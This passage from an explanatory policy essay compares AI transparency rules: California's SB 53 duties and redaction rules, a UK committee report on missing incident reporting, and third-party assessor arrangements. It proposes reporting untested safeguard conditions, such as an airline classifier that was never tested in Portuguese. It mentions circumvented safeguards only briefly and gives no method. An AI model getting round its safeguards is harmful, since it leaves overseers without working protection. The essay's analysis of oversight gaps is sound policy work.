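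The law's main duties apply to large developers of the most advanced models, so it would require nothing of the airline. Those developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a shorter report with each new model. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. They also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. They can be fined up to $1 million for false or misleading statements about these risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

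These requirements cover a developer's existing safeguards and past incidents. For example, the report on a new model has to list the languages the model supports, but not the languages in which anyone has tested its safeguards. A developer could comply fully without mentioning a gap like the one in the airline's classifier.

The law's redaction rules come closest to requiring a gap report, though they cover information missing from a document rather than gaps in the safeguards. A developer that removes information from a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years.

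Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares the law with ten principles, including safety and accountability, and finds only partial or vague agreement. It questions whether a law based on disclosure is enough to deal with catastrophic risk. Wang's experiment gives some reason for the same doubt, since a public body that receives a warning may be no more able to stop anything than a controller that only writes to a log.

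The United Kingdom has no comparable law. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a parliamentary report published in November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety. These include the lack of mandatory incident reporting, independent verification of safety claims, and any power to halt a deployment. The UK's AI Security Institute relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily when it tests their models. The committee notes that this does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree. The government does not have to follow the committee's recommendations.

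| Arrangement | What has to be disclosed | Are unenforced requirements included? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | METR's conclusions, with redactions that METR can reveal | Only if METR finds them and can publish them |
| OpenAI and four assessors | The assessors' findings, after any redaction or delay | Only if the assessors find them and can publish them |
| SB 53 | Safety practices, risk assessments, serious incidents and the reasons for redactions | No |
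| UK | Nothing specific to advanced AI models | No |

Mandatory incident reporting would help, but it reveals a gap only after something has gone wrong. In September, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited four large AI companies to give evidence. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists, among the possible questions, whether they would accept mandatory reporting of circumvented safeguards. Under such a rule, the airline would have to report the first disclosure in Portuguese but not the missing test that allowed it.

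It would also be practical to require test results both with and without safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, argues for this and finds that most companies report only one or the other. If a model complied with 60% of dangerous requests without its safeguards and 3% with them, a reader would know that nearly all the protection came from the safeguards and would be lost if they failed. With only the 3% figure, the reader couldn't tell whether the model was mostly harmless even without safeguards.

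A law could go further and require developers to state, for each safeguard they publish, the conditions in which they have tested it and the exceptions they know about. The law would have to define the requirements that every developer reports on, because otherwise a developer could shorten its list of gaps by promising less.
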